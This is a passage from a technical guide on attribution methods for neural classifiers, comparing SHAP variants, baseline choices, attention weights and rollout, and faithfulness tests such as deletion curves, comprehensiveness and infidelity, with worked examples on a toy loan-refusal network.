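GradientSHAP averages gradients instead. It picks a random baseline b from a chosen collection and a random point on the straight line from b to the input, then computes

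(xi − bi) × the gradient for feature i at that point

and averages over many draws. This is the expected-gradients formula of Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. If there is only one baseline, GradientSHAP becomes a random estimate of integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient along a single line, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out.

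For the example network, a point drawn from the half of the line nearer the input gives (3, 2, 2, 0), the same as B. A point drawn from the other half gives (3, 0, 0, 0). The average over draws approaches A slowly. If seven of ten draws fall in the nearer half, the average is (3, 1.4, 1.4, 0), which adds up to 5.8 instead of 5.

Agreement at this input is partly luck. If x3 is 0.5 instead of 1, the score is 4 and the methods diverge:

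| Method, for the input (1, 1, 0.5, 1) | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, or KernelSHAP with every set | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| GradientSHAP with very many draws | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The exact calculation switches each feature fully on or off. The last point needs both x2 and x3, so they share it equally. GradientSHAP raises all the features together, and x2 gets twice as much credit as x3 because it moves twice as far. More draws will not remove this difference, because GradientSHAP estimates a different quantity. Sundararajan and Najmi show that integrated gradients has its own uniqueness theorem, based on different axioms. An assessor who reports "SHAP values" without naming the version therefore omits a choice that can change the numbers.

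DeepSHAP can also give different attributions for networks that compute the same function but are wired differently. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x1·x2·x3 with every input at 1 and every baseline at 0, where the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. DeepSHAP gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) for a network that multiplies x1 and x2 first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for one that multiplies x2 and x3 first.

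### What replaces an absent feature

Most networks cannot accept a blank, so something has to fill the gap. The choice matters more than the choice of estimator, since a better estimator only gets closer to whatever quantity the replacement has defined. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, classify the options for a study of fraud analysts that used logistic regression and boosted trees, not neural networks. The main ones are:

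- Fixed baseline: each absent feature takes one reference value.
- Marginal: absent features take their values from randomly drawn real cases, whatever the present features are.
- Conditional: absent features take values that occur together with the present ones.
- Counterfactual: absent features take values from cases that received a different output, such as approved applicants.

Correlated features show how much this can change. Take the bank that refuses anyone who scores 2.5 or more, and suppose that x1 and x4 are always equal among its applicants. Both are 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest. The values of x2 and x3 are independent coin flips. The bank therefore approves exactly the applicants with x1 = 0. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), who scores 5, the Shapley values are:

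| Replacement | Average score with all features absent | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of zeros | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal, all applicants | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Conditional, all applicants | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual, approved applicants | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Under marginal replacement, x1 gets 1.5 because the average applicant already has half of x1's 3 points. Under conditional replacement, knowing that x4 is 1 also means knowing that x1 is 1. Whichever of the two is added first raises the expected score by 1.5 and the other adds nothing, so they split the credit even though the network ignores x4. The arithmetic is correct in all four rows, but x1 is the main reason for the refusal in one explanation, while all four features rank equally in another.

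A fixed baseline is the simplest choice, but it is often arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zeros, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. The same problem occurs in images because black pixels have a value of zero. Chen, Lundberg and Lee found that a baseline of zeros gave low attributions to the dark parts of photographs. When they averaged over 1,000 random baseline images, the dark parts received sensible attributions.

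Marginal Shapley values are exactly the average of the Shapley values computed against each baseline in the collection, so the choice of collection determines what the prediction is compared with. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a neural network's prediction that a 67-year-old man had a high risk of dying. His age and sex were the main reasons when he was compared with the general population, but compared with other men over 60, neither mattered and he may have had no cause for concern.

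The baseline can also be chosen to suit what the user can change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving a refused borrower a baseline with the borrower's own age, so that age receives no credit and the explanation covers only things the borrower can change. This makes the explanation more useful to the borrower but hides any effect of age, so an auditor looking for age discrimination would need a different baseline. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting refusal reasons, which involves the same choice because it ranks possible notices by the average baseline Shapley value of the reasons they contain.

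Some baselines make no physical sense. For networks that process physical fields, *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends a mean baseline for quantities such as density, which cannot be zero. On two test problems, switching between zero and mean baselines made no meaningful difference to its faithfulness scores. That result may not carry over to image classifiers, because *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that common baselines can favour particular attribution methods in tests that remove parts of an image.

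### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it with marginal replacement, assuming that the features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation is itself the right definition, because an explanation of a model concerns what happens when someone changes its inputs, and changing one input leaves the others unchanged. They used a two-feature version of the x1 and x4 example to show that conditional replacement can credit a feature the model never uses. In their view, researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately make it worse.

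The main objection to marginal replacement is that it runs the network on inputs that cannot occur. No applicant at the example bank has x1 = 1 and x4 = 0, yet the calculation uses the score for such an applicant. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots two correlated features and shows that some of these mixed inputs fall well outside the training data, where a model has to extrapolate.

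Suppose the bank trained two more networks, one with 3·x4 in place of 3·x1 and another with 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x4. All three give every real applicant the same score, so they fit the training data equally well. Marginal attributions credit x1 in the original network, x4 in the second and both in the third, while conditional attributions are the same for all three. This consistency is a strength if the user wants to know about the pattern that any accurate network would have learned, and a weakness if the user wants to know about this particular network.

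Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, based the choice on this distinction. They supported each side with one experiment using linear models. In the lending experiment, hypothetical applicants changed up to ten of their highest-ranked features to the average value. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed because a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model equals the change in score when that feature moves to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal values describe the model, but real applicants may be unable to change one feature without affecting others.

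The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The model tended to rely on a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional replacement spread the credit to the others. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want this, because she is trying to understand the disease rather than the model.

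An interpretability checklist assesses the network, so marginal replacement is usually the better default, except when searching for proxies. If a lender has removed a protected characteristic from its data, conditional attributions can show that the remaining features still carry information about it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality without body mass index, and conditional SHAP values still gave the index a nonzero attribution. They acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations could also find such proxies.

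Conditional values are also much harder to estimate. In an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, few people in a dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there is little data to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case in which no other person shares any of the applicant's values. Matching on exact values then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. One remedy is to train a second model to predict the average score from any subset of features, but that model's errors carry over into the explanation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tabular data to estimate the values.

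### What the assessor should record

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution rests on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Chen, Covert and colleagues ask researchers to report how they removed features, the baseline data, the estimation method and, if the method uses sampling, evidence that the estimates converged. Reproducing a neural classifier's scores requires four further details.

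The record should include the class being explained and whether its score is a logit or a probability. In explanation A, x1 has three times the attribution of x2. If the score of 5 is a logit in a two-class network, the Shapley values of the probability are about (0.339, 0.077, 0.077, 0), and the ratio rises to 4.4.

The assessor should save the actual values or rows used as the baseline, because "training data" is too vague a description. Replacing many rows with a few cluster averages is a common way to shorten the calculation, but Hwang and colleagues point out that this changes what is being estimated as well as the precision of the estimate.

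The **sample count** is the number of feature sets for KernelSHAP or the number of draws for GradientSHAP, along with the number of baseline rows. A random seed may not be enough to repeat the run, so it is safer to save the attributions. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed did not control the choice of feature sets when the software used only a sample of them.

Features in images and documents usually need to be grouped, partly because calculating attributions for thousands of separate pixels takes a great deal of computation. If the assessor treats x2 and x3 as one feature, A becomes (3, 2, 0), with two non-zero entries instead of three. Grouping can also change the total attribution. In the product x1·x2·x3, x1 and x2 get 1/3 each as separate features, or 2/3 in total, but 1/2 as a group. Adding up pixel attributions can therefore give a different answer from grouping the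 pixels before the calculation.

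## Reading attention weights as an explanation

Unlike SHAP values, attention weights take no extra computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most current text classifiers and many image classifiers, computes them every time it makes a prediction. They also look like an explanation, since each word or image patch gets a non-negative number and the numbers add up to 1. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported experiments that contradicted the common view that attention, in the words of a 2016 paper they quote, "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Their results started a dispute that later work on transformers has only partly settled.

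### How a layer computes the weights

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or image patches, and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer updates each vector with information from the others. It first computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update one token, it compares that token's query q with the key kj of each token j:

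sj = (q · kj) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns these match scores into attention weights,

αj = exp(sj) / [exp(s1) + … + exp(sn)]

and the layer adds up the value vectors in these proportions: α1·v1 + … + αn·vn. Many classifiers add a special classification token to the input and compute the class score from its final vector. People who read attention as importance therefore usually look at the weights that the layer used to update this token.

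Suppose a bank's network computes a refusal score from a note in an applicant's file. It has one attention layer, and each token's value is a single number that adds directly to the score once the layer has weighted it. The match scores for three tokens are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) | Change in score after deleting the token |
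|---|---|---|---|---|
| "account" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | +1.10 |
| "overdue" | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.61 |
| "repaid" | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.17 |

"Account" has the largest attention weight but contributes only 0.07 to the total score of 0.57, while "overdue" contributes 0.6. "Repaid" lowers the score, which its attention weight cannot show because attention weights are never negative. Like the fixed weights of explanation C, the attention weights also add up to 1 whatever the score is.

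Even the contributions are correct only while the weights stay fixed. Deleting "account" makes softmax divide its weight between the other two tokens, which raises their weights to 0.67 and 0.33 and the refusal score to 1.67. Although "account" had the most attention, it was lowering the score by taking up weight that would otherwise have gone to "overdue".

### Norm-weighted attention

The same thing happens in real networks. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, a widely used text transformer, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token, which only marks where a passage ends. Yet changing those weights did not affect its predictions.

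Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by looking at the vectors that the weights multiply. If uj is the value vector of token j after the layer's output transformation, the layer adds αj·uj to its result, so they measured the norm, or length, of that product:

‖αj·uj‖

Separator tokens that received large attention weights mostly had short vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for other tokens. A head can apparently do almost nothing by putting its weight on a token whose vector is short.

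Norm-weighted attention corrects the ranking in the refusal example, giving 0.07, 0.6 and 0.1. But a norm has no sign, so "repaid" now looks like a small reason for refusal. A vector with a large norm may also have no effect on the class being explained, because the norm measures only what enters the layer's output, and later layers can discard it.

### Many heads and layers

The refusal example has one set of weights, but the standard BERT model produces 144 sets for every prediction, because it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head is a separate copy of the attention calculation with its own queries, keys and values. The assessor must choose one set or combine them, and different choices can highlight different words.

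Depth causes a second problem. After the first layer, the vector at "account" already contains information from the other tokens, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on the word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect in a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an unknown-word symbol, recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed, and compared these changes with the classification token's attention. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

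Their main remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input words. Let Al be the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the heads. Rollout computes

Āl = 0.5·Al + 0.5·I

Rl = Āl · Rl−1, with R0 = I

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Rollout assumes that half of each token's information comes from its own position in the layer below and half through attention. Multiplying the matrices adds up all the paths by which information from a word could have reached the classification token.

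For example, in layer 1 of a two-layer network, the classification token might put all its attention on itself, while "account" puts all its attention on "overdue". In layer 2, the classification token puts all its attention on "account", so the last layer's weights give "account" 1 and "overdue" 0. Rollout treats the final classification token as half itself and half the "account" position, which is in turn half "account" and half "overdue", so the two words get 0.25 each.

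In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the word-replacement scores from 0.29 to 0.71. When Abnar and Zuidema used gradients as the comparison instead, the correlation rose only from 0.46 to 0.54. In a test of 100 samples on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, there was almost no gain, with correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. DistilBERT is closer to the classifiers an assessor is likely to meet than a small network trained on one point of grammar. Attention flow, a slower variant that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from each word, did about as well as rollout or slightly better.

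Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, so a separator with a large weight and a short value vector counts at its full weight in every layer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adds that rollout gives the same map for every class, so a developer in the tumour example who wants to know why the network chose type 2 over type 3 would get one map for both. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes rollout as empirically motivated without a theoretical justification.

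Gradient-weighted attention brings the class back in. The method Grad-SAM, as Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, present it, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative gradients to zero, and averages over all layers and heads:

M = average of A × max(0, ∂f/∂A)

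In the refusal example, the gradients with respect to the three weights are 0.1, 3 and −1. The products are therefore 0.07, 0.6 and 0, which match the true contributions except for "repaid", which gets 0. Chefer and colleagues replace the attention weight in this product with a relevance score traced back from the chosen class, then multiply the layers together much as rollout does.

Most of the improvement from gradient-weighted attention comes from the gradient, so a good result for this method is weak evidence for the attention weights themselves. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that Bastings and Filippova had already asked why researchers worried about the faithfulness of attention when gradient-based and similar measures of importance existed.

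### The dispute

Jain and Wallace worked mainly with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word and carry information from one word to the next. Their LSTMs read in both directions and had a single attention layer just before the output. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

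The first test compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On seven text-classification datasets, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.07 to 0.49, depending on the dataset and class, and the correlation with leaving out words ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. Replacing the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, so that each vector still stands for one word, raised the correlation with gradients to between 0.60 and 0.79.

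For the second test, they shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and kept everything else fixed. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative film review, the network had focused on "waste", but it gave the same score of 0.01 with the attention on "was". One exception was hospital notes in which the network found signs of diabetes. Changing the attention there did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

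Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently asked the easier question of whether attention ranks the inputs to the attention layer correctly. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their networks used recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders that mix only neighbouring words, or no encoder.

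In the recurrent networks that applied attention to whole sentences, removing the most-attended sentence changed the decision more often than removing a random one. On one dataset, removing the most-attended sentence changed the decision when removing the random one did not in 8.7% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. But in 84% to 90% of cases across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision. Some of this is expected, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and removing one leaves the others.

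Their comparison of rankings is stronger evidence against attention as an explanation. They removed items from the top of a ranking until the decision changed, so a better ranking should need fewer removals. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result for separately processed words.

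*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied to Jain and Wallace with experiments on the same kind of LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the low correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights. The parts of a network that compute attention are trained together with the rest, so inserting weights by hand for one text does not show that any trained network would produce them. And the explanation given by the original weights can be true even if others are possible.

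They also showed that some of the datasets were poor tests, because shuffling the attention weights proves little where the network does not need them. When they fixed all the weights to be equal, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes.

Another of Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments supports attention more directly. They trained a simple network that processed each word in isolation, and varied how the words were weighted. On the diabetes notes, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the LSTM's attention. The order was the same on the other three datasets, although the differences were smaller. Attention had clearly given more weight to words that are useful for the task, but this does not establish that those words caused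 the LSTM's decision on a particular text. They also confirmed that developers can train an accurate network to produce misleading attention weights.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and advised caution to anyone seeking the "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. Jain and Wallace's practical warning therefore still applies to an interpretability checklist.

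None of the three studies tested a transformer, so their correlations and percentages cannot be assumed to hold for BERT. Serrano and Smith named multi-head attention and self-attention among the variants that might behave differently. The shuffling result is also hard to transfer, because a transformer has attention in every layer and a change in one alters the inputs to the next. The problem of mixing does carry over, because attention was a poor guide when the encoder had already spread information between words, and a transformer does this in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema's drop from 0.69 to −0.11 within three layers shows the same problem in transformers. The objection that several explanations may be true also applies regardless of the type of network.

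### Attention on transformers since 2025

Eggen and colleagues, who work with text and image transformers, accept that attention weights do not directly determine a network's output, and cite a proof that the weights cannot be Shapley values. They still think attention is useful for building explanations, and propose computing Shapley values from gradient-weighted attention instead of from repeated runs of the network. They compared this method with established explanations and with plain attention weights on three metrics, and concluded that attention can add something meaningful to an explanation, which supports using attention as part of their method but not using attention weights alone.

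Some recent comparisons provide less evidence than they seem to. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares attention rollout with SHAP and integrated gradients on DistilBERT for film-review sentiment, but only qualitatively. It judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction, which is close to judging plausibility.

*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tested the faithfulness of four methods on vision transformers by removing 196 image patches in order of importance. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, rollout scored 0.27 and the other three scored 0.34 to 0.38, where higher is better. On two other datasets, rollout scored 0.15 and 0.18, and the rest scored 0.40 to 0.46. The paper's own method scored highest on all three datasets, but rollout also scored below the other two existing methods.

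*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that rollout, even when weighted by gradients, was less faithful than Grad-CAM on all four transformers tested. Grad-CAM combines a late layer's activations with their gradients.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports the clearest result in rollout's favour, using a small vision transformer to find defects in semiconductor wafers. On a deletion test where lower is better, rollout scored 0.221, Grad-CAM 0.492 and a random ranking 0.480. Rollout also beat the last layer's attention alone, scoring 0.211 against 0.367 in a separate run. On a second inspection dataset, the last layer's attention was the worst method. Rollout did better but still lost to RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the classifier's score. The contrast with the medical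 images suggests that whether Grad-CAM or rollout does better depends on the network and the data, so neither can be assumed to win on a new classifier.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. Rollout was consistently stable but poor at locating the object in the picture. Saifullah and colleagues had likewise found it the most stable method for document classifiers. This stability is weak evidence in rollout's favour, since its map does not depend on the class. Its poor localization may reflect the network rather than the explanation, since a classifier can use the background. The more practical finding is that rollout works on only one of the seven vision transformers in the benchmark, because the other six lack the single attention matrix for a classification token that it requires.

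Evidence from outside classification supports the same conclusion. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases with the most failures, someone looking at the attention weights could not have told the failures from the successes, because average attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and attention on the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both.

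*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still treats attention-based methods as one family of explanations for models like BERT. In recent work on text classifiers, though, raw attention and rollout often serve as baselines that new methods try to outperform, as in *Contrast-CAT* (2025). On current evidence, an assessor should not rely on attention as the only explanation of a transformer, but rollout is worth including where the network allows it because it takes little compute and occasionally outperforms other methods.

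### What an assessor can claim from attention alone

Attention weights support a statement about one step of the calculation, such as "in the last layer, averaged over 12 heads, 70% of the classification token's attention weight was on the first position." Such a statement is exact, and anyone with the network can check it. The assessor should always name the layer, the heads and any rollout or gradient weighting, since each choice can change the attention map.

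The weights alone do not show that the first word caused the decision, that it counted for the class rather than against it, or that a word with little weight did not matter. In the refusal example all three claims would be wrong, so a lender should not give the most-attended words as reasons for a refusal. A developer has more freedom to use the weights when choosing what to test. If attention falls on the marker in the corner of an X-ray, the developer has good reason to swap the marker and see whether the score changes. However, an absence of attention there does not justify skipping the test.

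To claim more, the assessor has to treat the attention map like any other attribution and test its faithfulness. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes a first step. It accepts attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, then removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks whether the predictions change. Serrano and Smith's results suggest comparing this with removing the same number of sentences at random, and with removing the same number ranked highest by a gradient method. If removing the high-attention sentences changes the predictions more than random removal but less than gradient-based removal, the attention map identifies relevant sentences, but the gradient ranking is a better explanation.

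## Testing faithfulness

To test whether an attribution is faithful, an assessor usually removes features from the input and records how the score changes. Features with large attributions should make a large difference. Researchers have turned this idea into many tests, which can disagree about the same explanation. The example network is small enough to show why:

f(x) = 3·x1 + 2·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) + 0·x4

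The score at (1, 1, 1, 1) is 5, and removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value of 0. The explanations to compare are A, the Shapley values (3, 1, 1, 0); B, the gradient (3, 2, 2, 0); and C, fixed weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) that do not depend on the network.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two curves for image classifiers. For the deletion curve, the tester removes pixels from the image, starting with the most important, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. For the insertion curve, the tester starts with a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

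Neither curve needs human judges, who might mark down a faithful heatmap when the network relies on something unexpected, such as the road around a car.

If fk is the score after k steps and there are d features, the area is

(f0/2 + f1 + … + f(d−1) + fd/2) / d

| Curve | Order of features | Scores after 0 to 4 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A and B | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 5, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.125 |
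| Deletion, C | x2, x1, x3, x4 | 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.375 |
| Deletion, random order | average of all orders | 5, 3.25, 1.83, 0.75, 0 | 2.08 |
| Insertion, A and B | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 0, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.375 |
| Insertion, C | x2, x1, x3, x4 | 0, 0, 3, 5, 5 | 2.625 |
| Insertion, random order | average of all orders | 0, 0.75, 1.83, 3.25, 5 | 2.08 |

A and B get the same areas because the curves depend only on the order of the features. C does worse than A and B. It still does better than a random order, even though it never used the network, because it happens to put the irrelevant feature x4 last.

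C also gives x1 and x3 equal weights, so the assessor has to decide which to remove first. Removing x3 first raises C's deletion area to 2.125, which is slightly worse than random. The assessor should therefore choose a rule for breaking ties before running the test.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the curves by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. The result is 2.25 for A and B, 1.25 for C and 0 for a random order. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) instead treats a larger deletion area as better, because it records how often the predicted class flips rather than how far its probability falls.

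### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a pair of measures that have become standard. They apply to a set R of features that the explanation selects, such as the k features with the largest attributions:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the network relied on the selected features. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, which means those features alone nearly reproduce the network's original score.

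| Selected feature (k = 1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| x1, from A and B | 3 | 2 |
| x2, from C | 2 | 5 |
| One feature at random, on average | 1.75 | 4.25 |

C does better than a random choice on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Removing x2 takes away 2 points because x3 is present, but x2 alone contributes nothing. With k = 2, the result again depends on how the tie is broken. If C selects x1 along with x2, it gets the same scores as A, 5 and 2.

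DeYoung and colleagues dealt with the choice of k by averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They also measured changes in probability, which are hard to compare between networks. If the example score is a logit in a two-class network, removing x1 lowers the probability by only 0.11 and removing x2 by 0.04, because the probability was already close to 1. A small drop can therefore mean a poor explanation or a very confident network. DeYoung and colleagues report a random ranking next to each result, which helps to distinguish the two.

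On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.06 for randomly chosen words, 0.13 for attention, 0.14 for gradients and 0.19 for LIME, which runs the network on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed best with the passages that people had marked as evidence, so it was the most plausible of the three methods but the least comprehensive. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a sufficiency of 0.58, worse than the 0.49 for random words. LIME's lead in comprehensiveness is partly to be expected, since LIME and the test both measure how altering the text changes the prediction.

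### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Curves and selected sets ignore the size of the attributions, so they can't distinguish A from B. Two other tests use the numbers themselves. The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, takes random sets S of a fixed size and computes

the correlation between Σ φi (over the features in S) and f(x) − f(x without S)

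where φi is the attribution of feature i. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's earlier faithfulness test is the version that removes one feature at a time.

Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measures the error directly. Let I be the amount by which the tester changes each feature. The attributions predict that the score will fall by φ·I, the sum of each attribution times its feature's change. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

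average of [φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Low infidelity is good. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but can make infidelity much worse.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, single features | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Correlation, all pairs | 0.94 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Infidelity, single features | 0.5 | 0 | 3.37 |
| Infidelity, all pairs | 0.67 | 0.67 | 9.09 |
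| Infidelity, x2 and x3 together | 0 | 4 | 1.21 |
| Infidelity, all four features together | 0 | 4 | 16 |

On single removals, A is off by 1 for both x2 and x3, which gives a mean squared error of 2/4 = 0.5, while B makes no errors. Removing x2 and x3 together lowers the score by 2. A predicts this drop correctly, but B predicts 4. C's prediction of 0.9 is closer than B's, which is a good reason not to rely on a single comparison.

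Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods each minimise infidelity for a particular choice of changes:

- The gradient is best for very small changes to one feature at a time.
- Occlusion is best for complete removals of one feature at a time.
- Shapley values are best when the tester draws sets of features with the KernelSHAP weights.

With those weights, B's total squared error is 2.5 and A's is 1.5. B's perfect result on single removals also depends partly on the input, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and removal is a large one. At (1, 1, 0.5, 1) the gradient is still (3, 2, 2, 0), but removing x2 lowers the score by 1 instead of 2.

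An attribution method can score best on a faithfulness test because the method and the test perform nearly the same calculation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that a method which zeroes features and measures the effect should in theory get the best possible score on a deletion test that also zeroes them. For linear models, *Back to the Baseline* proves that occlusion, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input are all optimal when the deletion test replaces features with zeros, and that the plain gradient is optimal when the test adds uniform noise instead.

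For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, since scattered missing pixels take away little information that their neighbours do not also carry.

### Randomising the network's weights

C did better than random in several of these tests without using the network at all. A different kind of test catches it by changing the network instead of the input. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure, which Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018:

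1. Compute explanations for a set of inputs.
2. Replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer.
3. Compute the explanations again for the same inputs.
4. Compare old and new explanations, for instance by rank correlation or with a measure of image similarity.

One test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If an explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. A second test compares the original network's explanations with those of a network trained on random labels.

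Suppose we replace the example network's weights of 3, 2 and 0 with the random values 0.5, −1 and 2. A becomes (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2) and B becomes (0.5, −1, −1, 2). Both have a rank correlation of −0.33 with their original explanations. C is still (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0), a correlation of 1, so it fails. A real test should repeat the randomisation several times, because one set of random weights could resemble the trained ones by chance.

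Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that listed A's features in reverse order would also change with the weights but would be badly wrong. The test works best as part of the faithfulness gate, alongside a removal test that checks whether the explanation is accurate.

Relying on removal tests alone would be a mistake, because they can give good scores to explanations that ignore the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested a simple edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the classifier. The edge detector was among the best performers when the least important pixels were removed first, a test in which the best explanation should make the classifier's score change most slowly.

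### The choices inside a removal test

The two rows for pairs in the table above use the same six altered inputs. A and B tie on infidelity, but A is ahead on the correlation. Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices in each test: the comparisons (which altered inputs to use), the assessment (how to judge the network's response to each one), and the aggregation (how to combine those judgements into one number).

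They rewrote eight published criteria in this form and checked that each version still ranks explanations exactly as the original does:

| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any specified changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets of one size, set to baseline | Predicted and actual change, as a pair | Correlation |
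| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Fall in score | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top features replaced with random values, more at each step | Fall in score | Average |
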